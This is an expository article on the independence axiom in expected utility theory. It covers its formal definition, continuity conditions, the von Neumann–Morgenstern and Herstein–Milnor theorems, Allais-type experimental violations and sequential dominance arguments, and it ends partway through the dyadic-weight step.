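# The independence axiom for lotteries and the step from local to global independence

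## Lotteries, mixtures and the independence axiom

The independence axiom is a condition on how a person ranks gambles. Suppose someone prefers gamble A to gamble B, and a coin, fair or biased, will decide whether they get the gamble they choose or a third gamble, C. The axiom requires that they still choose A. Expected utility theory, the standard economic account of choice with known probabilities, relies on this axiom. In the theory, a person gives each prize a utility number and ranks gambles by their probability-weighted average utility.

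Critics of expected utility theory usually target the independence axiom, but many of their alternative theories keep part of it. Some of these parts are weak, while others imply the full axiom when combined with a few assumptions that look mild, so a theorist can assume full independence without meaning to. Exact definitions are needed to tell the two kinds apart.

### Lotteries, mixtures and rankings

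A lottery is a probability distribution over prizes. Three prizes are enough for most purposes: nothing, $40 and $100. A lottery over these prizes is a list of three nonnegative chances, in that order, that sum to one. For example, (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) gives nothing with chance 0.2, $40 with chance 0.5 and $100 with chance 0.3, and (0, 1, 0) gives $40 for certain.

The mixture αp + (1−α)r gives lottery p with chance α and lottery r with chance 1−α. The number α is the mixing weight and r the mixing partner. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, works out the mixture of (0.7, 0.3, 0) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) with weight 0.6 on the first. The first entry is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.5, and the whole mixture is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). We can picture a biased coin that picks one of the two lotteries, but the mixture is a single lottery, and the theory does not represent the coin. Treating any two procedures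 with the same final chances as the same object is already an assumption about people, though it is easy to overlook.

A person's preference ranks lotteries. Given lotteries p and q, the person may find p at least as good as q, q at least as good as p, or both, in which case the person is indifferent. The ranking is a weak order if it is complete, so that the person can compare any two lotteries, and transitive, so that p is at least as good as r whenever p is at least as good as q and q is at least as good as r.

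Completeness fails for someone who ranks one lottery at least as high as another only if its average payout is no lower and its chance of paying nothing is no greater. This person cannot compare a sure $40 with a fair coin flip for $100, because the flip has a higher average payout ($50) but also a higher chance of paying nothing. Transitivity fails for someone who ignores any difference of less than five percentage points in the chance of winning $100. This person is indifferent between a 50% chance and a 47% chance, and between 47% and 44%, but prefers 50% to 44%.

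A preference satisfies independence if, for all lotteries p, q, r and all weights α strictly between 0 and 1, p is at least as good as q exactly when αp + (1−α)r is at least as good as αq + (1−α)r. Let p be a sure $40 and q a fair coin flip for $100, and suppose a person prefers p. Under independence, the person must also prefer p's mixture to q's whenever both are mixed with the same lottery in the same proportions. For example, if p and q each get a weight of 0.2 and the rest goes to "nothing", the person must prefer a 20% chance of $40 to a 10% chance of $100. If the rest goes to a sure $100 instead, the person must prefer a 20% chance of $40 and an 80% chance of $100 to a 90% chance of $100 and a 10% chance of nothing.

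The usual argument for the axiom, as Machina (1990) puts it in *Choice Under Uncertainty*, is that if the coin lands tails, the person gets r whatever they chose, and if it lands heads, they are back to choosing between p and q, so there seems to be no reason to choose differently. The argument requires the person to treat what would have happened on tails as irrelevant to what is worth having on heads, and people who break the axiom tend to reject that requirement.

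The words "exactly when" also matter, because preferences can satisfy one direction of the axiom without the other. Suppose the only prizes are nothing and $100, and a person cares only whether $100 is possible. This person is indifferent between all lotteries with some chance of $100 and prefers any of them to a certainty of nothing. If one lottery is at least as good as another, it remains so when both are mixed with a third in the same proportions, so one direction holds. The reverse direction fails when a sure $100 and a sure nothing are each mixed half and half with $100. The first mixture is still a sure $100 and the second is an even chance of $100, so the person is indifferent between them despite preferring $100 to nothing.

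### Two kinds of continuity

A weak order that satisfies independence may still have no utility representation. Suppose someone prefers the lottery with the smaller chance of nothing and uses the chance of $100 only to break ties. Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery shrinks every difference between their probabilities by the factor α and never reverses one, so this ranking satisfies independence. Yet it places a sure $40 above every gamble between $100 and nothing, even one that pays $100 with chance 0.999. Ozbek (2023), in *Expected utility, independence, and continuity*, makes the general point with a ranking that uses one expected utility function and breaks ties with a different one. This ranking satisfies independence, but no real-valued function represents it.

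Archimedean continuity excludes such a person. It requires that if p is better than q and q is better than r, then some mixture of p and r is better than q and another is worse. For someone who finds a sure $40 as good as a 60% chance of $100, a 70% chance is better than the $40 and a 50% chance is worse.

Mixture continuity requires that, for any lotteries p, q and r, the weights α at which αp + (1−α)r is at least as good as q form a closed set (one that contains its end points), and that the weights at which it is at most as good as q do too. In the 60% case, these sets are the intervals from 0.6 to 1 and from 0 to 0.6, ends included. The person who cares only whether $100 is possible violates this condition, because the chances of $100 that are as good as a sure $100 are all those above zero, and that set is not closed. The same person trivially satisfies Archimedean continuity, because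 that condition applies only where three lotteries differ strictly in rank, and this ranking has only two levels.

Mixture continuity is the stronger of the two conditions, and for a weak order it implies the Archimedean one. Suppose p is better than q and q is better than r. The weights on p at which the mixture of p and r is at most as good as q form a closed set that does not contain 1, so the mixture is better than q at weights just below 1. The same argument near 0 gives a mixture that is worse than q.

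### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that these conditions suffice for expected utility. As Ozbek states the theorem, a weak order over lotteries satisfies independence and Archimedean continuity if and only if it has an expected utility representation. Such a representation assigns each prize a utility number so that lottery p ranks at least as high as lottery q exactly when p's probability-weighted average utility is at least as great as q's.

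The proof shows how to find the utilities. Give "nothing" utility 0 and $100 utility 1. Independence implies that a gamble between $100 and nothing gets better as the chance of $100 rises, so there is a threshold chance below which the gamble is worse than a sure $40 and above which it is better. At the threshold, the person is indifferent. If the gamble there were better than $40, Archimedean continuity would give a mixture of it with "nothing" that was still better than $40, but this mixture would have a chance of $100 below the threshold, which is impossible. A similar argument shows that the gamble cannot be worse. The threshold, say 0.6, is therefore the utility of $40.

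The second use of independence is substitution. The lottery (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) is a half-and-half mixture of a sure $40 and (0.4, 0, 0.6). The person is indifferent between a sure $40 and a 60% chance of $100, so by independence they are also indifferent to replacing the $40 in the mixture with that gamble. The result pays $100 with chance 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6 and otherwise nothing, so the original lottery is worth exactly as much as a sure $40. The same replacement turns every lottery into a gamble between $100 and nothing, and the chance of winning the $100 is the lottery's expected utility. The person can therefore compare two lotteries by comparing these chances.

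Only the zero point and the scale of the utilities are arbitrary. Multiplying the utilities 0, 0.6 and 1 by 100 and adding 10 gives 10, 70 and 110, which rank all lotteries the same way. Squaring the original utilities gives 0, 0.36 and 1, which keeps the three prizes in order but moves a sure $40 from above the fair coin flip for $100 to below it. Machina points out that utility in ordinary consumer theory is different, because any order-preserving transformation of it represents the same preferences. Li has since formalized the whole argument, both existence and uniqueness, in Lean, software that checks proofs line by line.

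### The probability triangle

Lotteries over three prizes can be drawn on a flat diagram. The horizontal axis shows the chance of nothing and the vertical axis shows the chance of $100; the remaining probability is the chance of $40. The possible lotteries fill a right-angled triangle, with the sure $40 at the origin, the certainty of nothing at the right corner, and the certainty of $100 at the top. Moving up shifts probability from $40 to $100, and moving left shifts it from nothing to $40, so lotteries improve toward the upper left.

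The mixture αp + (1−α)r lies on the straight line between r and p, a fraction α of the way from r to p. Mixing both p and q with r in this proportion multiplies the length of the segment joining them by α and moves it toward r, without changing its direction.

Now take the utilities 0, 0.6 and 1, and write x for the chance of nothing and y for the chance of $100. Expected utility is 0.6(1 − x − y) + y, which simplifies to 0.6 − 0.6x + 0.4y. This is constant along an indifference curve, a set of equally good lotteries, so each curve is a straight line of slope 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. In general, according to the online economics handbook EconPort, the slope is the utility gap between the middle and the worst prize, divided by the gap between the best and the middle one. Adding a constant to all the utilities or rescaling them does not change this ratio.

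The axiom also implies directly, without any utility numbers, that indifference curves are straight and parallel. If p and q are equally good, independence makes the mixture αp + (1−α)q as good as αq + (1−α)q, which is just q. So every point on the segment from p to q is as good as its ends. An example shows why the lines are parallel. The sure $40, at (0, 0), and the 60% gamble for $100, at (0.4, 0.6), are equally good. Mixing each half and half with "nothing", at (1, 0), gives lotteries at (0.5, 0) and (0.7, 0.3), which independence makes equally good too. The line through them again has slope 1.5, and both have an expected utility of 0.3. Mixing with other lotteries or in other proportions moves the segment to other parts of the triangle, always with the same slope.

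A single slope therefore describes a person's entire ranking of the triangle, as Machina notes. Lines of equal average payout have slope 40/60, or about 0.67. The person with slope 1.5 is risk-averse, because they accept a given rise in the chance of nothing only if the chance of $100 rises by much more than is needed to keep the average payout the same. Having the same slope throughout the triangle is a demanding requirement, and the choices that the economist Maurice Allais made famous suggest that many people's indifference lines fan out instead.

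### How the axiom came into the open

Von Neumann and Morgenstern did not list independence among their axioms. *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences* (Fishburn and Wakker, 1995) traces the omission to their treatment of "utilities", which were in effect whole classes of equally good lotteries. Von Neumann and Morgenstern applied mixing to these classes, which makes sense only if it does not matter which member of each class one picks. That assumption is independence for indifferent lotteries. They compared utility with physical quantities such as mass, where addition relies on a similar assumption that swapping an object for another of equal mass leaves the total unchanged. Experiments have settled the question for mass, but for lotteries the assumption is the point in dispute.

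Marschak (1950), in *Rational Behavior, Uncertain Prospects, and Measurable Utility*, added the missing assumption as a fourth postulate on rational choice, and John Nash used it in his paper on bargaining in the same issue of *Econometrica*. Neither claimed to have discovered it. From letters and personal communications, Bleichrodt, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Nash was a first to axiomatize expected utility*, conclude that Nash probably reached it on his own, while Marschak's paper grew out of exchanges with colleagues at the Cowles Commission, an economics research institute. Norman Dalkey had explained in 1949 where the original theory implicitly made the assumption, but few people noticed. Edmond Malinvaud published the explanation in 1952.

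Fishburn and Wakker also report an early dispute about whether a condition weaker than independence is enough for expected utility. Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage claimed in 1948 that expected utility follows if preferences are quasi-concave and quasi-convex, which means roughly that a mixture never ranks above or below both of its components. In 1950 Paul Samuelson convinced Savage by letter that these conditions were too weak and that the proof needed the full independence axiom.

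### Four senses of "local"

Theorists have since relaxed the axiom in four ways. The first is to fix the mixing weight, usually at one half, and require only that two equally good lotteries stay equally good when each makes up half of a mixture with any third lottery. Israel Herstein and John Milnor derived expected utility from this condition in 1953. The second is to limit which lotteries the axiom covers. Ozbek's scale independence allows only the worst prize as the mixing partner, while in *Pure Risk* (2026) independence holds among lotteries whose prizes all lie in one domain, a group of prizes that the person's preferences single out. The third is to require independence only among lotteries that are close to one another, so that it covers, say, a comparison of (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) with (0.21, 0.48, 0.31) but not one of a sure $40 with a coin flip for $100. The fourth is to drop the axiom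 and assume only that a smooth function represents the preference. The function's derivative at each lottery then gives an expected utility ranking that is accurate for very small changes.

The derivative condition differs from the other three because it constrains a function rather than choices directly. Ke and Zhao (2023), in *From Local Utility to Neural Networks*, object to it for this reason and look for a notion of closeness stated in terms of preferences alone.

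Every expected utility maximiser meets all four conditions. It is harder to establish when a preference that satisfies one of the restricted forms must satisfy independence in full. When it must, a theorist can derive expected utility from weaker assumptions. Anyone who rejects the full axiom, because of the Allais choices or for some other reason, must then also reject the restricted form or give up one of the assumptions that link the two. These assumptions are completeness, transitivity, continuity, and the convexity of the set of lotteries, which ensures that every mixture of its members is also in the set.

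## Why the axiom is often assumed only in a weaker form

Theorists have two main reasons for assuming less than the full independence axiom. First, many people make choices that violate it. Allais published the best-known violations in 1953. Second, the usual arguments that a rational person would obey the axiom need more premises for the full version than for weaker ones.

### The Allais choices

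In *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*, Gustafsson (2020) restates Allais's choices as four gambles in dollars instead of the original francs. People choose between Gambles 1 and 2, and separately between Gambles 3 and 4.

| | 1% chance | 10% chance | 89% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Gamble 2 | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
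| Gamble 3 | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| Gamble 4 | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people prefer Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. Gamble 1 makes them millionaires for certain, and they would rather not risk that. Under Gambles 3 and 4 they will probably get nothing, so a prize five times as large seems worth a chance of winning that is one percentage point lower.

No utility numbers can produce both preferences. Write u(0), u(1) and u(5) for the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million. Preferring Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 requires

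u(1) > 0.01u(0) + 0.10u(5) + 0.89u(1), or 0.11u(1) > 0.01u(0) + 0.10u(5).

Preferring Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 requires

0.90u(0) + 0.10u(5) > 0.11u(1) + 0.89u(0), or 0.01u(0) + 0.10u(5) > 0.11u(1).

These contradict each other.

We can trace the contradiction to independence by writing the gambles as mixtures. Let p be a sure $1 million, and let q pay $5 million with chance 10/11 and nothing with chance 1/11. Gamble 1 gives p with chance 0.11 and $1 million with chance 0.89, and Gamble 2 is the same with q in place of p. Gambles 3 and 4 also give p and q, respectively, with chance 0.11, but otherwise pay nothing. If Gamble 1 is at least as good as Gamble 2, independence implies that p is at least as good as q, and therefore that Gamble 3 is at least as good as Gamble 4. So anyone who prefers Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 violates the axiom.

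In the probability triangle for these prizes, the steps from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 and from Gamble 3 to Gamble 4 both go 0.01 to the right and 0.10 up, so both have slope 10. Someone who rejects the step near the origin, where the sure million lies, has indifference curves steeper than 10 there. If they accept the same step near the right-hand corner, their curves must be flatter than 10 there. Independence forbids this change in slope, which is called fanning out.

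The two gambles in each pair share an 89% chance of the same prize, which is $1 million in Gambles 1 and 2 and nothing in Gambles 3 and 4. Under independence, changing that shared prize should not reverse people's choices. When it does, economists call the reversal the common consequence effect.

### The common ratio effect and the appeal of certainty

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky made a simpler kind of violation famous in 1979. When their subjects chose between a sure $3,000 and an 80% chance of $4,000, 80% took the sure money. But when they chose between a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000, most preferred the $4,000 gamble. Each new option gives a 25% chance of getting the corresponding old one and otherwise nothing, so independence requires the same choice both times. This reversal is called the common ratio effect because the ratio between the chances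 of winning is 5 to 4 in both choices. Allais had also proposed an example of this kind. *Is it All Connected?*, a study of how such behaviours go together in the same people, found that the common ratio and common consequence effects are related to each other and to risk aversion.

Kahneman and Tversky attributed the reversal to a certainty effect, in which people give extra weight to certain outcomes relative to merely probable ones. Allais similarly thought that people care especially about security when it is close at hand, but behave as expected utility maximisers far from certainty. If he was right, a theorist could keep independence for most of the triangle and give it up only near sure prizes.

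The economist David Dillenberger proposed a weaker axiom, negative certainty independence, which applies only when a risky lottery is at least as good as a sure prize. The risky lottery must then remain at least as good when both are mixed with the same third lottery in the same proportions. If the sure prize is better, mixing may reverse the preference, as it does for Kahneman and Tversky's subjects. Positive certainty independence instead requires only a preference for the sure prize to survive mixing. Which axiom describes people better depends on whether mixing reverses their preferences for the sure prize or for the risky lottery.

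### Where independence fails

Experimental results on this are mixed. Andreoni and Sprenger (2011), in *Uncertainty Equivalents*, support Allais's view. They found that expected utility does well away from certainty but fails near it for about 40% of subjects. They also found strong evidence against probability weighting, the part of Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory that replaces probabilities with distorted weights. The simplest model that fit their data was one in which people like certainty for its own sake.

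Jain and Nielsen (2024), in *A Systematic Test of the Independence Axiom Near Certainty*, suspected that earlier experiments had tested too narrow a range of lotteries. Experimenters typically pick a sure payment that most people will prefer to the gamble, so the switches they can observe are mostly away from certainty. About a third of the 143 common ratio experiments in a recent survey used exactly Kahneman and Tversky's numbers. Jain and Nielsen instead used 45 risky lotteries spread evenly over the triangle for $10, $20 and $30, and asked subjects to choose between each lottery and a sure $20. In separate questions, presented in random order, subjects chose between the same two options after mixing, with weights of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25.

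The experiment had 265 subjects, mainly undergraduates at Ohio State University. Each made 68 choices and was paid according to one of them, drawn at random. For 118 subjects, the mixing partner was a sure $10. When these subjects had chosen the sure $20 over a risky lottery, they switched to the riskier option in 15% of the mixed questions, as the certainty effect predicts. When they had chosen the risky lottery, they switched to the safer option in 39%. Jain and Nielsen call this second pattern the reverse certainty effect, and it made up two thirds of the violations. For the other 147 subjects, the mixing partner gave each prize with equal chance, and the rates were almost the same, at 14% and 37%.

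Random error could explain part of this gap. Suppose someone always prefers the safer option but picks the wrong one in 10% of questions. They will seem to violate independence in 10% of the mixed questions after correctly choosing the sure $20, but in 90% after mistakenly choosing the risky lottery. Jain and Nielsen allowed for this by comparing questions where most people chose the safe option with questions where an equally large majority chose the risky one. The reverse certainty effect was still more common, but it was weaker when they repeated the experiment online with 95 new subjects. In the online choices that involved a sure $20, violations were more common after a safe choice (29%) than after a risky one (24%).

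Laboratory data also count against Allais's idea that people obey independence far from certainty. If he were right, subjects would switch only between the original question and the mixed ones. But over three quarters of the choice patterns that violated independence included a switch among the mixed questions, none of which offered a sure prize.

Burghart, Epper and Fehr (2014), in *The Two Faces of Independence*, left out sure prizes. In each question, participants in Zurich chose one of nine lotteries on a straight line in the triangle, and every lottery gave all three prizes some chance. The analysis covered 110 participants, who chose from 14 such lines with prizes of 0, 20 and 40 Swiss francs and again with prizes of 20, 40 and 60.

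For a continuous weak order that always prefers larger chances of better prizes, independence is equivalent to two conditions together, betweenness and homotheticity. Betweenness requires a mixture of two lotteries to rank between them, or equal to both if they are equally good, which makes indifference curves straight. Homotheticity requires two equally good lotteries to stay equally good when both are mixed with the worst prize. Ozbek's scale independence restricts the mixing partner in the same way.

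Hardly anyone's choices fitted either condition perfectly, so Burghart and colleagues counted people as satisfying a condition if they came closer to it than 95% of simulated random choosers. Of the participants, 37, about a third, satisfied independence. Another third satisfied homotheticity but not independence, and so violated betweenness. The rest failed both independence and homotheticity. A standard common ratio test would not detect the second group's violations, because it mixes both options with the worst prize, and these people choose consistently in that case.

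Two thirds of the participants failed a fairly lenient test of independence in the part of the triangle where Andreoni and Sprenger found that expected utility did well. Lucia (2023), in *What Drives Violations of the Independence Axiom?*, found that whether people satisfy independence may depend on the mixing partner. He recruited 300 young Americans online and gave each of them 74 choices between lotteries with prizes of $1, $7 and $20. The partner was a sure $1 for one group and a lottery with a 90% chance of $1 for another. For a third group, it alternated between a sure $1 and a sure $20.

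Lucia then compared expected utility plus random error with models that also allowed exceptions at or near certainty. The models with exceptions fitted the choices significantly better for all 17 sets of related questions in the group whose partner was always a sure $1, but for only one of the 17 in the alternating group. The alternating group violated independence slightly more often than the other group, but its violations did not cluster around certainty. The apparent importance of certainty may therefore come partly from always mixing with the worst prize.

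In Lucia's three groups, the certainty effect accounted for only 30% to 46% of the violations in choices that included a sure $7. People also violated independence more when they reported low confidence in a choice or took longer over it. When unsure, they tended to pick the risky lottery over the sure prize, the opposite of what negative certainty independence would suggest.

These findings conflict, and it is unclear which would hold up across a wider range of prizes and designs. Andreoni and Sprenger's result supports a theory that gives up independence only near certainty. The laboratory results of Jain and Nielsen, of Lucia, and of Burghart and colleagues suggest that such a theory would miss many violations. Other kinds of violation probably remain to be found. *Non-Allais Paradox and Context-Dependent Risk Attitudes* (2024) reports laboratory violations that some of the most prominent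 alternatives to expected utility cannot accommodate. The economists Mullainathan and Rambachan trained a neural network to predict choices in a large public dataset and used it to generate new problems on which expected utility should fail. In paid experiments, people violated expected utility on these problems about as often as they do on the Allais and common ratio choices.

### Whether people regard their violations as mistakes

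Violations matter less to a theory of rational choice if people would correct them on reflection. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested this with 110 laboratory subjects. The subjects first selected the rules they wanted their choices to follow from a list that included independence, five other standard axioms, and a rule opposite to each, to check whether subjects would endorse any rule they were shown. A selected rule might later replace a subject's own choice in deciding their payment, which gave them a reason to answer honestly. They then chose between lotteries. Finally, the experimenters pointed out any conflicts between a subject's choices and selected rules, and the subject could change the choice, drop the rule, do both or do neither.

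Subjects selected the standard axioms 85% of the time and the opposite rules 10% of the time. When they resolved a conflict between a choice and a standard axiom, they changed the choice to fit the axiom 79% of the time, compared with 36% for the opposite rules. Nielsen and Rehbeck concluded that many people want to follow the standard axioms and will revise their choices to do so.

The 79% leaves out conflicts that subjects did not resolve. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data and found that subjects changed their choice to fit the axiom in 218 of 468 conflicts with a standard axiom, or 47%. When they looked at each axiom separately, only two showed a clear tendency for people to correct their choices more for the standard axiom than for its opposite: transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Despite its name, the latter is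 separate from the independence axiom. It says that taking away an option someone did not choose should not change what they choose.

Bayle and colleagues found no such tendency for the independence axiom itself, and neither did Nielsen and Rehbeck in an earlier online experiment devoted to it. About 75% of the online subjects endorsed independence and 25% endorsed its opposite, but subjects revised conflicting choices to fit either rule at the same rate, 31%. Bayle and colleagues also ran a new experiment with 451 people, but it tested the independence of irrelevant alternatives, so it adds no evidence on this point.

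People therefore seem to like the independence axiom when someone explains it to them, but don't seem especially inclined to fix their violations of it. Bayle and colleagues suggest that the axiom is harder to apply than transitivity, so people may not recognise a violation when they see one. Some people may also violate the axiom intentionally. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) modified Nielsen and Rehbeck's design and tested four axioms, including a relative of independence called branch independence. About 25% of participants made choices that clearly violated an axiom, and nearly 70% of those violations were intentional rather than mistakes.

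### Choices between nearly identical lotteries

The Allais choices involve lotteries that are far apart, and independence might be more plausible when the options are close together. Ke and Zhao motivate their work on local independence with a thought experiment of this kind, which starts with a variant of the Allais choices. One choice is between a sure $1 million and a gamble with a 10% chance of $1.5 million, an 87% chance of $1 million and a 3% chance of nothing. The other is between a 13% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $1.5 million. They expect most people to take the sure million in the first choice and the 10% chance of $1.5 million in the second, which violates independence.

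Ke and Zhao then bring the options closer together. They raise the worst prize from nothing to $0.5 million and cut the weight from 0.13 to 0.013 on the part where the options differ. People now choose between a sure $1 million and a gamble that pays $1.5 million with chance 1%, $1 million with chance 98.7% and $0.5 million with chance 0.3%. In the companion choice, one option pays $1 million with chance 1.3% and the other pays $1.5 million with chance 1%, and both otherwise pay $0.5 million. Ke and Zhao suggest that the appeal of the sure $1 million may now be too weak to cause a reversal.

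This is plausible, but they report no data. If people did stop reversing, the reason could be that the options were closer together or that nobody could leave with nothing, since the example changes both at once. It would also be hard to tell preferences from errors in an experiment when the options differ so little. Jain and Nielsen found that violations became more common as mixing brought their lotteries closer together, rising from 22% of choices at a weight of 0.75 to 27% at 0.25, and they mention error as a possible cause.

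The two options within each choice are close to each other, but the two choices are far apart. The choice that includes a sure $1 million lies near one corner of the triangle, and the other lies near the corner for $0.5 million. A condition that covered only lotteries in a small region would therefore not connect the two choices. Ke and Zhao also point out that requiring independence to hold fully around every lottery would imply the full axiom. They therefore adopt weak local independence, which requires only that preferences between lotteries close to a given lottery stay the same when both are mixed with that lottery.

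### Sequential dominance arguments

The evidence so far is about what people do, so a defender of independence can reply that people are often irrational. To show that violations are irrational, defenders usually rely on sequential dominance arguments. These describe a series of choices and chance events in which anyone who violates the axiom is forced to act against their own preferences. Gustafsson develops such arguments for several versions of independence and lists the premises that each one needs.

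A weak version of the axiom says only that if p is better than q, then mixing both with r in the same proportions does not make q's mixture better than p's. Even this is violated by Kahneman and Tversky's typical subject, who prefers a sure $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefers a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. Suppose they have a 25% chance of getting to choose between the sure $3,000 and the 80% gamble, and otherwise get nothing. At the start, planning to take the $3,000 gives them a 25% chance of $3,000, and planning to gamble gives them a 20% chance of $4,000, so they prefer the plan to gamble. But if they get to choose, they prefer the $3,000. Whichever they take, they act against either the preference they had at the start or the one they have when they choose.

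This argument needs only two premises. The first, which Gustafsson calls prospect guidance, is that a rational person never follows a plan, now or later, if they prefer what another available plan offers. The second is that rational preferences never force anyone, in any possible situation, to violate a requirement of rationality.

If we accept these two premises, the common ratio effect is irrational, but Allais's common consequence choices need not be. Someone who is indifferent between the sure $1 million and the 10/11 chance of $5 million can make the usual Allais choices without violating the weakest version of the axiom. Gustafsson therefore argues separately for a condition that covers the Allais choices directly, namely that changing the mixing partner must not reverse a strict preference.

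Suppose that a fair coin decides whether someone chooses between Gambles 1 and 2 or between Gambles 3 and 4. Gambles 1 and 4 each cost a dollar, and Gambles 2 and 3 are free. If the person's Allais preferences are strong enough to outweigh a one-dollar fee, they will pay whichever way the coin lands. Before the flip, planning to pay gives them a 5% chance of $5 million, a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of nothing, less a dollar in every case. Planning to take Gambles 2 and 3 gives exactly the same chances without the fee. So they prefer the free plan before the flip, even though they will prefer to pay once they face either choice.

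This requires two more premises. The first is that a strict preference always survives some small worsening of all the prizes. Without this, the fee might be enough to change the person's mind. The second, a dominance principle, is that one lottery is better than another if we can pair their prizes so that each prize in the first is better than an equally likely prize in the second. Both premises should be acceptable to people who dislike risk. Gustafsson notes that the philosopher Lara Buchak, who defends the Allais preferences, accepts an even stronger dominance principle.

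### What the full axiom needs

Neither of these conditions is strong enough to imply expected utility, even when we add completeness, transitivity and Archimedean continuity. Gustafsson proves this with a theory that he admits is implausible. In this theory, outcomes are good, neutral or cancelling. A chance of a cancelling outcome offsets an equal chance of a good one, though cancelling outcomes are not bad. The value of a lottery is its chance of a good outcome minus its chance of a cancelling outcome, or zero if that difference is negative.

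In this theory, mixing can turn a strict preference into indifference but can never reverse it. A sure good outcome has value 1, so it is better than a sure neutral outcome, which has value 0. If each is mixed half and half with a cancelling outcome, the first mixture has value 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and the second would have value −0.5, which the theory raises to 0, so the mixtures are equally good. Because the value changes continuously with the probabilities, the theory also satisfies mixture continuity, so the stronger continuity condition does not rule out this case either.

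To get expected utility, we need a version of the axiom in which the better lottery's mixture is always strictly better. Suppose that p is better than q, but that their mixtures with r are equally good. If we make every prize in p slightly worse, but keep the resulting lottery, p⁻, better than q, then the mixture of p⁻ with r should be worse than the mixture of p with r and so, by transitivity, worse than the mixture of q with r. Since p⁻ is still better than q, this is a reversal of the kind that the two-premise argument already rules out.

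The step showing that p⁻'s mixture is worse relies on a stronger dominance principle, under which worsening only some of a lottery's prizes makes the lottery worse. The theory with cancelling outcomes violates this principle, since replacing the good outcome with a neutral one leaves the mixture equally good. The argument also assumes transitivity, completeness, and the premise about small worsenings. Without completeness, the person might be unable to compare the two mixtures.

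The same premises support the full axiom with "exactly when" and the version that Marschak and Nash used for equally good lotteries. Completeness is the most awkward premise. Gustafsson thinks that sequential dominance arguments cannot show that rationality requires it, so a defender has to justify it some other way. A theorist who starts with a weaker version of independence has less to defend, and can argue for that version separately from the assumptions that would turn it into the full axiom.

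### Sticking to a plan

Most people who reject these arguments reject prospect guidance. The philosopher Edward McClennen defended one such view in 1990, which he called resolute choice. A resolute person picks the plan they like best at the start and carries it out, even if they would choose differently when facing a later choice on its own. In the common ratio example, they plan to gamble, and they still gamble if they get the chance to take the $3,000. In the coin-flip example, they take Gambles 2 and 3 and never pay the dollar, so they avoid the dominated result.

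People who violate independence and are not resolute do worse. Suppose the person in the common ratio example foresees that they will take the $3,000 if they reach the choice. They would pay a small fee in advance to secure the 20% chance of $4,000, even though they could have had it for free by sticking to the plan. Gustafsson uses a case like this to show that foresight alone does not prevent this loss.

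Defenders of independence think the resolute person is irrational at the moment of choice. That person could take $3,000 and would rather have it than the gamble. The 75% risk of getting nothing has already passed, so it is hard to see why it should still affect what they do. The resolute person can answer that they chose between whole plans, and that the risk they ran is part of what they chose. The original argument for the axiom raises the same disagreement over whether what would have happened on tails matters once the coin has landed heads. Prospect guidance assumes that it does not. Someone who gave up independence because they think it does matter has no reason to accept prospect guidance, and without that premise even the two-premise argument for the weakest version fails.

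## From even-chance mixtures to every mixing weight

Herstein and Milnor proved that even-chance independence implies independence for every mixing weight if preferences are also complete, transitive and continuous. Even-chance independence requires only that equally good lotteries stay equally good when each is mixed half and half with the same third lottery. It is easier to defend than full independence because it covers a single mixing weight and doesn't apply when one of the two lotteries is better than the other.

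### The Herstein–Milnor theorem

Suppose a weak order over lotteries satisfies mixture continuity and even-chance independence. Then, as Qin and Shubik (2015), in *A note on uncertainty and perception concerning measurable utility*, restate the theorem, there is a function U that represents the ranking and satisfies

U(αp + (1−α)r) = αU(p) + (1−α)U(r)

for all lotteries p and r and all weights α. Mathematicians call such a function linear. It is unique up to the choice of zero point and scale.

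With finitely many prizes, a linear U is an expected utility. For example, the lottery (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) is a mixture of getting nothing for sure, $40 for sure and $100 for sure, so by linearity its utility is 0.2U(nothing) + 0.5U($40) + 0.3U($100). Since every expected utility maximiser satisfies independence in full, the theorem implies that any continuous weak order satisfying the fair-coin version of the axiom satisfies all of it.

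The theorem applies to the Allais choices even though their mixing weight is 0.11 and none of the four gambles involves a fair coin. If someone has the usual Allais preferences, and their preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, they must violate even-chance independence somewhere. The theorem does not show which lotteries are involved in the violation.

In the MIT lecture notes *Expected Utility*, Denti (2015) explains why Herstein and Milnor stated continuity in terms of mixing weights. They wanted a theorem that did not depend on any measure of how close two lotteries are, and mixture continuity uses only the closeness of the weights, which are numbers between 0 and 1. Denti also warns that the theorem is much harder to prove from the fair-coin axiom than from the full independence axiom. Most of the extra work is in extending independence from even-chance mixtures to every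 mixing weight.

### Repeated halving

The first step extends the axiom from the weight 1/2 to all dyadic weights, which are fractions whose denominator is a power of two, such as 3/4 or 5/8.

Take equally good lotteries p and q, any partner r, and the weight 3/4. The lottery ¾p + ¼r is a half-and-half mixture of p with ½p + ½r. We can turn it into ¾q + ¼r by replacing one component at a time:

1. Even-chance independence makes ½p + ½r as good as ½q + ½r.
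2. Mixing both of these half and half with p shows that ¾p + ¼r is as good as ½p + ½(½q + ½r).
3. Replacing the remaining p with q shows that ½p + ½(½q + ½r) is as good as ½q + ½(½q + ½r), which is ¾q + ¼r.

By transitivity, ¾p + ¼r is as good as ¾q + ¼r. The mixing partner is r in the first line, p in the second and ½q + ½r in the third, so the argument depends on the axiom holding for every partner.

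Other dyadic weights come from simpler ones in the same way. If the result holds at some weight w, mixing half and half with r gives it at w/2. Mixing half and half with p, and then replacing that p with q, gives it at 1/2 + w/2. Starting from 1/2, these steps give 3/4, then 3/8, 11/16 and 27/32.

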